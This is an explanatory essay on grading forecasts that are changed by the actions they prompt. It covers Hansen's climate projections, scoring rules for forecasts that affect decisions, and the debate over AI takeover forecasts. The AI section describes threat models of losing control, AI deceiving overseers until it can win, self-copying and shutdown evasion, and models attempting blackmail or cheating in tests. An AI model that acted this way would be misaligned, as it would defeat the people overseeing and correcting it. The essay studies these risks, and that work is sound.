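Voiding protects the warner from blame for a disaster that prevention may have stopped. But it removes the 80% forecast, the only one on which the two people disagreed, and so leaves them tied. If people always act on the warnings, it also prevents anyone from catching a forecaster who exaggerates. And conditions rarely hold exactly, so a strict judge would void nearly everything. Even the fairly lenient evaluation of the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub kept less than a third of the material.

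### Comparing places that acted with places that did not

If some places ignore the warning, what happens there can show which forecast was better. Suppose a town does nothing and escapes. The sceptic gave this a 95% chance and the warner 20%, so the result favours the sceptic by nearly 5 to 1. If the town suffers the disaster, the result favours the warner by 16 to 1. Three or four such towns would usually be enough to decide between the two forecasts.

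Comparing towns that acted on a warning with towns that ignored it works only if they face the same danger and one town's actions don't protect another. Both conditions are hard to guarantee. For example, a town on a hill may ignore a flood warning because its residents know they are safe. Comparisons between countries over Y2K and COVID-19 ran into similar problems. No such comparison is possible for the ozone layer, because all countries share the same one.

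### Hansen's 1988 climate projection

When there is no comparison case, researchers can sometimes work out what a forecaster's model would have predicted if it had used people's actual behavior. The best-known example concerns James Hansen, a NASA scientist who told the US Senate in June 1988 that global warming had begun. He and his colleagues had simulated the climate under three scenarios for future emissions. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, compared the simulated warming with the observed warming from 1984 to 2017.

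| Scenario | How Hansen's team described it | Warming per decade |
|---|---|---|
| A | Emissions eventually "on the high side of reality" | 0.33°C |
| B | "Perhaps the most plausible of the three" | 0.28°C |
| C | Deeper cuts than people had generally imagined | 0.16°C |
| Observed | | 0.19 to 0.21°C |

Scenario B was clearly too warm, and one reason is that its emissions were too high. Hansen's team designed the scenarios in 1983, four years before the Montreal Protocol, and expected CFCs to keep increasing. In Scenario A, CFC emissions grew by 3% a year, according to Climate Audit's *Hansen Scenarios A and B* (2008). CFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and Climate Audit's *Hansen 1988* (2008) calculates that in this scenario they come to contribute nearly twice as much to the greenhouse effect as carbon dioxide. Countries phased them out instead. Methane and nitrous oxide also grew more slowly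 than the team assumed, but its carbon dioxide figures for A and B were close to the actual ones.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, corrected for such errors. They did not literally run the old models again. Instead they used *forcing*, the change in the planet's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause, in watts per square metre. For each model and for the real world, they calculated how much warming came with each unit of forcing and multiplied it by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

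implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

A model that responds correctly to greenhouse gases should get this figure about right even if its authors guessed the emissions wrongly.

Between 1988 and 2017, Scenario B projected about 54% more warming than occurred, while its forcing grew 27% faster than in reality. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model produced roughly 21% too much warming per unit of forcing. The wrong emissions therefore explain about half of the excess. The remaining 21% is within the uncertainty of the measurements, so Hausfather and colleagues count the corrected projection as consistent with observations. Part of it may also arise because model trends use air temperature everywhere, while the records use water temperature at sea. This difference alone makes a model's trend look about 7% too high.

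RealClimate reached a similar result by scaling down Scenario B's warming to match the real forcing, which gives 0.20 to 0.22°C per decade. It estimates that the excess forcing almost equals the overestimate of CFCs, because the other errors roughly cancel. It adds that Hansen's model was probably somewhat too sensitive. The model's long-run warming for doubled carbon dioxide was 4.2°C, and about 3.6°C would have matched the record better.

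Hansen's projection was not self-defeating, although people's actions helped make it too high. Governments phased out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol because of warnings about ozone, not because of his projection. Other reasons for the error had nothing to do with any warning. Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics, names the collapse of the Soviet Union alongside the Protocol as an event that changed emissions. Scientists have also lowered their estimates of methane since the 1980s, so part of the methane error came from the earlier estimates.

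### The record of seventeen projections

Hausfather and colleagues applied the same correction to 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change in temperature.

| | Temperature alone | Corrected for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Projections consistent with observations | 10 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
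| Average skill | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| UN climate panel (IPCC), 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

The correction did not raise the average skill, because it made some projections look worse. This makes it more convincing than a correction that could only excuse failures. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection was almost exactly right about temperature, but only because his model was too sensitive and he expected too little forcing, and the two errors cancelled. Several other models of the 1970s had the same two faults, because they ignored the time the oceans take to warm and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide.

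The method breaks down in Scenario C. Forcing stays roughly constant after 2000, but the oceans keep warming for decades in response to earlier emissions. The model therefore shows a lot of warming for each unit of new forcing and appears too sensitive, although it is the same model as in A and B. Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, acknowledges that the correction does not work well in this case. Running the original program with the real emissions would avoid the problem, but this requires a working copy that has not been modified since.

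"Consistent with observations" is also a fairly easy standard to meet. It means the 95% range for the difference between model and reality includes zero, so a projection is more likely to pass when the data are poor. One projection from 1970 passed with a corrected skill of 0.51 and a range from −0.11 to 0.94.

### Objections to the correction

Some critics think Hansen should get no correction. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Hausfather Climate Model Paper Not What It's Cracked up to Be*, from an advocacy group, grades him on Scenario A because he called it "Business As Usual". His paper called B the most plausible, so this is partly an argument about which of his words to grade. (Schmidt, who defends the projection, also has a connection to it. He is one of Hausfather's co-authors and works at the NASA institute where Hansen built the model.)

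Commenting on Gavin Schmidt's post, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. took a more moderate position. He saw no point in faulting Hansen for not predicting emissions, but maintained that the forecasts "ran hot". Another reader replied with a comparison to smoking. A doctor tells a patient the risk of cancer from no cigarettes, one pack a day and two packs a day, and the patient smokes one and a half. The patient's choice of an amount between them doesn't make the doctor's figures wrong. Pielke and this reader are answering different questions. Scenario B was too warm as a forecast of temperature, but much less wrong as a forecast of the warming a given amount of greenhouse gas would cause.

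The economist McKitrick (2020) argues that the observed trend was steeper because the eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the early 1990s and El Niño events warmed some later years. When he removed both effects, the trend since 1988 fell from 0.20 to 0.15°C per decade, and only Scenario C matched it. However, he found that the difference between the two trends was not statistically significant.

His second objection is that temperature and forcing change over time in different ways, so comparing them directly can give misleadingly precise results. When he compared their year-to-year changes instead, the ranges for the real world became so wide that they included zero and negative warming. He concludes that the records are too short to test the models this way. If he is right, the corrected comparison is equally weak evidence for the models' success or failure.

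Scorers must also decide what counts as an input. Zaragoza Comendador (2020) excuses the IPCC's 1990 projection for CFCs and similar gases, because emissions were far lower than the panel expected, but not for carbon dioxide. In his account, people probably emitted more carbon dioxide than the panel's business-as-usual scenario assumed, but less of it stayed in the air. The panel had assumed that over 60% would remain, which was a mistake about nature. Correcting for the forcing removes this error along with the error in emissions, which is partly why the projection's skill rises from 0.63 to 0.86. A fairer correction would replace only what people decided, such as how much they emitted, and leave the scientific assumptions unchanged.

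The method could test Hansen's model because people removed only part of the cause and the temperature kept rising. A sceptic who thought greenhouse gases had no effect would have predicted no warming and scored 0. If action had removed the danger entirely, a corrected model and the sceptic would both have predicted that nothing would happen, so the method could not have distinguished between them.

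### Grading the parts and the early signs

The warner and the sceptic must disagree about something besides the final outcome, or their forecasts would not differ so much. Suppose the danger is that a dam will burst. The warner thinks there is a 90% chance that it has a deep crack, and the sceptic thinks 10%. Before repairing the dam, engineers drill into it and find the crack. The warner's Brier score for this forecast is 0.01 and the sceptic's is 0.81.

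This works because the engineers inspected the dam before anyone changed it. Tests of embedded chips before 2000 were similar, and showed that experts had greatly overestimated how many would fail. For slower dangers, the equivalent is an early sign that appears before the precautions take effect.

Forecasters can also grade something the precautions cannot affect. Salting a road doesn't change the air temperature, so a town can check the temperature afterwards to see whether the advice to salt was good, even if it salted the road and nobody crashed. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proves that scoring a recommendation this way gives an adviser a reason to be honest, provided the result used for grading does not depend on the decision. For a flood warning, forecasters would grade the predicted rainfall rather than the predicted number of flooded houses. No such measurement exists for the end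 result of CFC use, because the precautions changed the ozone layer itself.

Confirming one part of a warning does not prove the whole warning. A dam with a confirmed crack might have stood for another century without repairs, and only leaving it unrepaired would have shown that. People can also pick whichever parts favour their side. Both problems are smaller if the warner and the sceptic agree beforehand which measurements would change their minds and say how each would affect the final probability.

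### Judging whether it was right to act

Sometimes nobody can find out who was right about the danger. People can still judge whether the government acted sensibly by asking whether the precautions were worth their drawbacks, given the evidence at the time.

Suppose the disaster would cost $10 billion and prevention costs $1 billion. If the warner is right, prevention reduces the risk by 75 percentage points, which is worth $7.5 billion on average. If the sceptic is right, it is worth nothing. A minister who thinks the warner has a probability *w* of being right should act if

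*w* × $7.5 billion > $1 billion

which means that *w* has to be more than about 13%. The minister could reasonably think that the sceptic was probably right and still pay for prevention. Later proof that the danger was small would not make this a bad decision.

This approach needs an honest record of what people knew at the time, which is hard to reconstruct in hindsight. It evaluates the minister's decision but does not show whether the warner was skilled. It can also justify almost anything if the imagined disaster is large enough. For a disaster costing $10 trillion, a *w* of about 0.013% would be enough. A fair assessment therefore has to include the harm that precautions cause and the other dangers the same money could reduce. It should also consider cheaper options, such as waiting for better evidence or repairing things as they fail, as Quiggin recommended for Y2K.

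### Why paying for accuracy can backfire

An organisation might try to prevent bad warnings by paying forecasters according to their scores. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is proper when a forecast cannot affect the event. But if someone bases a decision on the forecast, the forecaster also influences which prediction gets graded.

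The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out this problem in 2010. Boeken and colleagues give a version with two possible actions, such as two relief plans. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has 25%. A minister picks whichever plan the forecaster rates higher and pays the forecaster according to the Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better.

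| | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Minister picks | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 25% | A | −0.25 |
| Dishonest | 20% | 25% | B | About −0.19 |

The expected scores come from weighting each possible outcome by its true probability:

Plan A: −(0.50 × 0.50² + 0.50 × 0.50²) = −0.25

Plan B: −(0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25²) ≈ −0.19

The dishonest forecaster gets a better score because plan B will probably fail, so its outcome is easier to predict. The minister ends up with half the chance of success. Nobody discovers the lie, because the false 20% forecast was for a plan the minister never tried.

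The same incentive can inflate a warning. Suppose the true risk of disaster is 20% without action and 5% with it. On the ordinary Brier score, where lower is better, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.16 if nobody acts and about 0.05 if the government does. If the government acts only when the risk without action is above 50%, the forecaster gains by claiming that this risk is 80%. Conversely, if disaster is 99% likely without action and 30% likely with it, the forecaster expects a better score by persuading people that action is useless.

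Chen and colleagues describe a related problem in markets that pay people for improving on the previous forecast. A manager will hire whichever of two developers the market rates as more likely to finish on time. The market gives developer A 60% and developer B 80%. An expert believes that the true figures are 70% and 80%, so she can improve only A's figure, and she is paid for that only if the manager hires A. She therefore has a reason to push B's figure below 70%, although B is the better choice.

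Asking for a single unconditional forecast does not avoid the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues found that when a forecast influences the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the event's probability once the forecast has been made. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

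### Choosing at random

One repair is to choose an action partly at random, so that any forecast might count. Chen and colleagues combine this with a weighting, in which the organiser divides each score by the probability of the action it concerns. Suppose the minister follows the forecast 90% of the time and picks the other plan 10% of the time. The score for the unlikely plan counts ten times as much, which exactly makes up for how rarely it comes up. On average, each plan then contributes its full score whichever one the forecaster recommends:

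Honest: −0.25 − 0.19 = −0.44

Dishonest: −0.34 − 0.19 = −0.53

The dishonest forecast for plan A now costs the forecaster 0.09, and recommending the more predictable plan brings no advantage.

Chen and colleagues prove that markets of this kind can make honesty the single best policy only if every action has some chance of being chosen. This is reasonable when the decisions are small and frequent. A city could, for example, leave a few randomly chosen streets unsalted if they were quiet enough. But a government that used the method for a catastrophic danger would occasionally have to let the catastrophe happen. It could make that choice very unlikely, but a score with a 1-in-1,000 chance of counting has to be multiplied by 1,000. As the chance approaches zero, the amount the organiser might have to pay grows without limit.

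Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that people often cannot commit to choosing a terrible option at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

Boeken and colleagues offer a repair that doesn't require deliberate randomness but does require repeated cases. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected Brier score has two parts:

expected Brier score = (*p* − *f*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

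The first part is the forecaster's error. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and gives a dishonest forecaster a reason to favour plan B. The organiser can estimate the second part and subtract it if there are at least two comparable results for each action that people take, but rare disasters seldom provide them. After the subtraction, an honest forecaster expects the same score from either plan. A lie about a plan that nobody tries still goes unpenalised, but it no longer improves the expected score.

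### Paying for good results

Another solution is to give the forecaster a share in the decision maker's result. If the minister pays only when a relief plan succeeds, the honest forecaster has a 50% chance of being paid, compared with 25% for the dishonest one. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2020 that sharing the result in this way gives forecasters an incentive to recommend the best action.

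However, the forecaster earns the same for any figures that lead to the same choice. If the minister would choose plan A either way, saying it has a 95% chance of success pays the same as saying 50%. Boeken and colleagues solve this by adding a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference between the best plan and the next best, or the forecaster might again gain by steering the minister towards a worse plan. The minister therefore needs to know roughly how large that difference is before hearing the forecast.

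The payment also has to reflect everything the decision maker cares about, including the cost of precautions. If it depended only on whether disaster was avoided, a forecaster would profit from recommending every precaution available. Hudson points out that people's goals are often hard to express as a payment rule, and that the outcome may change what they want.

Forecasters may also have their own reasons to prefer one decision, such as a research budget that depends on public alarm. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs scoring rules for experts with such interests. To offset them, the decision maker has to know something about what the expert stands to gain.

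Tying a forecaster's payment to the result gives them a reason to be honest, but it does not show anyone else whether a particular warning was right, because the forecaster would receive the same payment whether prevention had worked or the danger had never existed.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to pay each forecaster the difference between their own score and the average score of the others. The payments add up to zero, so nobody gains by steering the minister towards a plan that is easier for everyone to predict.

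In the example, suppose one forecaster honestly gives plan A 50% and a rival falsely gives it 20%. Under Hudson's simplest rule, the minister believes the more favourable forecast for each plan, and so picks A. The honest forecaster's expected score is −0.25 and the rival's is −0.34, so the rival loses 0.09. If both had lied, either could have gained 0.09 by telling the truth instead. Hudson proves that this kind of scoring rule leads to honest forecasts for the best action, and that no other kind does if it treats all forecasters, actions and outcomes alike.

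Hudson had AI forecasters in mind and tested the idea on small neural networks in a simulated problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained on their own scores became better at predicting the chosen action, partly by influencing the choice, but their forecasts across all actions became less accurate. Networks trained to compete improved on both measures, and the simulated decision maker got better results.

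The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, but the warner and the sceptic disagree about them. If the minister believes the more favourable forecast for each option, the sceptic's 5% makes doing nothing look as safe as acting, and cheaper. The minister would do nothing, and if the warner is right, there is an 80% chance of disaster. Hudson also studies a rule that averages the forecasts, which would put the risk of doing nothing at 42.5%. The minister would probably act, and because both people put the risk of acting at 5%, they would get the same score, with no reward for having been right about the risk of doing nothing.

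Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, suggests paying human forecasters a fixed salary instead, with a penalty if an audit finds that they misreported. A fixed salary removes any reward for influencing the outcome. An auditor could read a forecaster's notes, check the calculations and compare the public figure with private ones. But Chan admits that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one. To decide whether the warner's 80% forecast was reasonable, an auditor would have to understand the danger about as well as the warner did.

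## The forecast that AI will eventually gain the advantage

Some AI researchers predict that AI systems will become more capable than people, and that people will then lose control of them and perhaps die. Others think this is very unlikely. Unlike the forecasts about famine or Y2K, this one is unresolved, so people can examine its wording before they have a result to explain away.

### Who predicts what

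The best-known version is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Soares now leads. "It" is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone "builds an artificial superintelligence using anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

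This forecast is conditional. It is also a warning, because it comes with a proposed way to prevent the harm, an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Soares kept to the condition when the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him whether superhuman AI would kill us all, limiting his answer to AI built with "anything remotely like modern methods".

MIRI's *The Problem* attaches a different condition, putting the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond soon and aggressively. This figure combines the probability that somebody builds superintelligence with the probability of extinction if they do. If the two probabilities are equal, each must be at least about 95%, since 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. The claim is therefore stronger than a 90% chance of extinction if somebody builds superintelligence.

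The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a conditional forecast with a vaguer outcome. The campaign group PauseAI quotes him in *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* as saying that if we continue with our current approach, "we will eventually lose control over the machines".

Other researchers give unconditional figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on social media that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports this alongside a recent interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but said that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. MIRI quotes Hinton giving a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years on one occasion and putting the existential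 threat at "more than 50%" on another.

Yudkowsky has made unconditional forecasts too. In a 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he called survival "unattainable". He also told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. That figure leaves almost no chance that a treaty will work. If Roose dies of something else, the forecast's Brier score will be 0.99, nearly the worst possible, even if the conditional forecast in the book was right.

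Some people expect AI to gain the advantage gradually rather than through a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) of "a substantial risk of eventual human disempowerment" as AI replaces people at work, in government and in culture. They argue that economies and states have served human interests because they needed human participation, and that this need will disappear.

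Extinction, loss of control and gradual disempowerment are different events, and a person can think one likely without expecting the others. The calculations below are for loss of control.

### The case against the conditional forecast

Some critics reject the warning itself, because they think people could probably build very powerful AI with something like today's methods and keep it safe. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make the most forceful case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

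Barnett and colleagues' most important argument is that engineers will have many chances to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, but that the methods must work at the first attempt once it is. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp break. They compare future AI to Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world. AI systems would pass through a similar stage, in which they could resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and engineers could find and fix problems then. This is how cars and aeroplanes became safer, and how chatbots became more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

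Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to test safely is in a different situation from one that could kill everyone. Kraus thinks they do not show why the difference should be so abrupt. But even if progress is gradual, the critics are right only if the faults of weaker systems resemble those of stronger ones. If a dangerous fault appears only when an AI can defeat its overseers, years of practice on weaker systems may not help engineers.

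Barnett and colleagues also dispute a comparison between AI training and evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution favoured people who survived and had children, yet produced people who crave ice cream, and that training could likewise give an AI goals its developers never intended. The critics reply that natural selection can change only genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life. Training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network, so they expect it to shape the result much more predictably. They compare training to raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest, since the child will very probably come to condemn it too.

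Even an AI with bad goals might fail to take over. Kraus points out that intelligence is not the same as power. Companies could better protect their systems from theft, laboratories could make it harder to obtain a dangerous virus, and cheaper AI models could monitor the more capable ones for signs of a plot. Other AI systems might oppose a takeover, although Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to side with each other instead of with humans.

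Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that the reliability of AI agents lags so far behind their abilities that they could not yet carry out a takeover. He expects that gap to close, so his argument is a reason to doubt that a takeover will happen soon, but not that one will happen eventually.

These objections make near-certainty hard to defend. Kraus identifies three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what people will do before superintelligence arrives. Suppose disaster requires a bad answer to all three, and someone gives each bad answer an 80% chance, given that the earlier answers were bad. The chance of disaster is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Reaching 90% would require nearly 97% for each. But the objections do not show that the danger is small, and Kraus thinks it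 is far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

### How the warning can be right and the prediction wrong

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance of losing control if somebody builds superintelligence without a solution to the problem of controlling it. She thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody will do so, and a 2% chance of losing control otherwise. Her unconditional forecast is

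P(loss of control) = 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.196

or about 20%. Like the agronomist with her two famine forecasts, she can honestly give both figures. If nobody builds it, anyone who flatly predicted that AI would take over was wrong, but her 90% may still have been right.

Two people with very different beliefs could both arrive at an unconditional figure of about 11%, close to Hubinger's, so which beliefs someone holds can't be inferred from the figure alone.

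| | Danger if someone builds it without a solution | Chance that someone does | Unconditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks it deadly but unlikely | 90% | 10% | 11% |
| Thinks it likely but fairly safe | 12% | 90% | 11% |

If both learn that a company is about to build superintelligence without a solution, one estimate jumps to 90% and the other barely changes.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that estimates of AI risk vary widely partly because people make different unstated assumptions. Some assume that companies will invest heavily in safety or that governments will regulate strictly, and others assume that they won't. Stating these assumptions would remove this part of the disagreement, but MIRI would still disagree with Barnett and colleagues about the danger under the same assumptions.

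### What each outcome would show

The warner puts the danger at 90%, while a sceptic puts it at 5% under the same condition. They agree that the risk is 2% otherwise.

| What happens | Probability the warner gave | Probability the sceptic gave | Which forecast the outcome favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds it without a solution | No test of the 90% | No test of the 5% | Neither |
| Somebody does, and people keep control | 10% | 95% | The sceptic's, by 9.5 to 1 |
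| Somebody does, and people lose control | 90% | 5% | The warner's, by 18 to 1 |

If nobody builds the AI, the outcome favors neither the warner nor the skeptic, for the same reason as when a government acts on any warning. If somebody builds it and no harm follows, that is strong evidence against the warner. A reader who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the warner only about a 10% chance, and even a reader who had been 90% sure of the warner should end up close to 50%.

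Someone who correctly predicts human extinction might never get credit for it. Harford describes the usual way to test forecasters, developed by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is to get a precise forecast with a deadline and then wait. He drily calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans. Nobody would be left to record the success, so the public track record of extinction warnings can stay the same or get worse, but it can't improve. No prediction of human extinction has ever come true, but nobody could have observed anything else. If people survived a loss of control over AI, someone could still judge the forecast.

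### A condition that can stretch

No outcome can count against a warning that people will lose control of AI "without adequate safeguards". The safeguards must have been inadequate if people lose control, and adequate if they keep it. The warning therefore gives no information about how dangerous AI is.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the worst of this by naming methods instead of results. But "anything remotely like current techniques" is still vague, because AI techniques change every year. If somebody builds superintelligence in 2040 and everyone survives, a defender of the book could say that the techniques of 2040 no longer resembled those of 2025. The word "superintelligence" is also vague. Kraus quotes the book as describing AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, and also AI that is "smarter than humanity collectively". If a system met only the weaker description and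 did no harm, the defender could say that it was not real superintelligence.

Sceptics can do the same. If a company lost control of its AI, a sceptic who had expected gradual testing to keep AI safe could say the company had not tested properly.

Forecasters can solve this problem by choosing a condition that people can check before they know the outcome. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 skilled forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The participants gave separate figures depending on whether AI models reached stated scores on particular tests, and whether governments and companies adopted stated safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI matched a team of top virologists on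 a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most expected this to take until after 2030, but a model had already done it by April 2025. Because the condition was a test result, nobody had to argue about whether it had been met.

The harm needs an equally clear definition. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that, on current trajectories, 18 of 24 types of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a 0.3% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2030. The two panels almost certainly had different sizes of catastrophe in mind.

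### Why "eventually" is hard to refute

Yudkowsky and Soares say that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", but they do not claim to know when. They are sure of the outcome but not of how it will come about, much as Malthus was sure that something would check population without knowing what. Because their forecast has no deadline, it cannot be proved wrong by any particular date. If governments paused AI development for 30 years, that would neither confirm nor refute the forecast, because somebody could still build superintelligence afterwards.

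A pause might also have to last a very long time. If it has a 5% chance of breaking down each year, the probability that it survives 50 years is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

or 8%. The result depends heavily on the yearly risk.

| Chance of breakdown each year | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If the pause has any constant yearly risk of failing, it is certain to fail eventually. This is the best argument for the word "eventually" in the forecast, but it assumes that the risk never falls. If the risk started at 5% a year and halved every ten years, perhaps because inspectors got better at finding secret projects, the pause would have about a 36% chance of lasting forever.

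A pause doesn't need to last forever if researchers use the time to find a solution. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* calls for delaying superintelligence "for as long as necessary", which allows for this. If there is a 5% chance each year that the pause breaks down and a 5% chance that researchers find a solution, the chance that the solution comes first is about one half. That is much better than the 8% chance that the pause would last 50 years. But researchers would also have to recognise a correct solution, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people can currently tell which proposals are right.

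People who disagree about the risk from AI this century may also disagree less about the long run. In a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023, people worried about AI gave a 20% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Sceptics gave 0.12%. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a broader range of disasters, including a major fall in population or very low well-being, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The gap narrowed partly because the question was broader, but part of the dispute seems to be about when AI will become dangerous.

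Forecasters can give part of the claim a date. In spring 2026 the institute asked its panel of experts about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as affordable AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. The median date, if it came, was 2050. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. MIRI expects faster progress, and wrote in 2025 that it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. If development continues without a pause and no such AI exists by 2045, that will be modest evidence against MIRI's timeline.

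A forecaster can set a deadline for the danger without knowing when the AI system will be built. They could predict, for example, that people will lose control within ten years of the first system passing an agreed test. A pause in development would delay the start of that period, but once a system passed, the forecast would be proved right or wrong within ten years. Ehrlich set no such rule for his famine forecast, and his revised edition extended it by a decade.

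### Early signs agreed in advance

If nobody ever builds superintelligence, no outcome will test the warner's 90% forecast. Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast "counterfactually correct" if it is right about what would have happened under a condition that never held. A warning that everybody obeys can be correct only in this sense, so evidence other than the outcome has to support it.

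The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the behaviour of existing AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a model that attempted blackmail in a test, another that cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". They think such behaviour is to be expected from systems with alien motives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are recognisably human, and that most chatbots rarely behave this way. Both sides were explaining behaviour that had already happened. To use it fairly as evidence, they would have needed to say beforehand how often they expected it.

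Suppose a warner gives an 80% chance that an agreed sign will appear by 2030, and a sceptic gives 20%. If the sign appears, the odds of the warner's view over the sceptic's rise by a factor of 4, and if it doesn't, they fall by the same factor. Three such signs, if independent and all pointing the same way, would shift the odds by a factor of 64, more than the outcome itself would in the earlier example. Real signs are seldom independent, so the true shift would be smaller.

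In the 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such signs. It brought together 22 people. The worried side was made up of AI experts, and the other side was mostly *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. Yet the institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the sides by only about 1 point. Neither side moved much towards the other during the project.

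A single sign changed so little partly because the two groups disagreed about many later steps. A sceptic can accept that an AI could copy itself and still doubt that it would want to harm anyone or would succeed if it tried. Several signs, each testing a different step, would therefore be more useful than one dramatic demonstration.

MIRI argues that there is "no reliable way to spot early warning signs", and that a superintelligent opponent would not reveal its intentions. If dangerous AI behaves well until it can win, good behaviour is weak evidence of safety. Bad behaviour then needs careful interpretation too, because it can be evidence of danger only if good behaviour is at least slight evidence of safety. MIRI partly answers this difficulty by predicting that the first models to attempt deception will be bad at it and that later ones will be better. People might therefore catch weaker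 models deceiving them and then see fewer cases as models improved. Successful safety work would also produce fewer cases, so researchers would need to inspect the models' internal workings to tell which had happened.

Signs of capability are easier to observe. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, worked with the institute on a pilot survey in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the effects on society if AI achieved certain results in AI research. A separate annual survey, which Epoch AI analysed with two partners, asks people to predict measures of AI progress. This helps to track the outlook behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and its abilities then surge.

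AI capabilities have repeatedly advanced faster than forecasters expected. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists several underestimates, including the 5% chance that leading forecasters gave in the summer of 2026 of AI solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. In the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the AI that later takes over the world can solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, when it finishes training. Its makers do almost no safety testing, which Kraus finds implausible. Solving such a problem shows great mathematical ability, but not whether an AI would turn on people.

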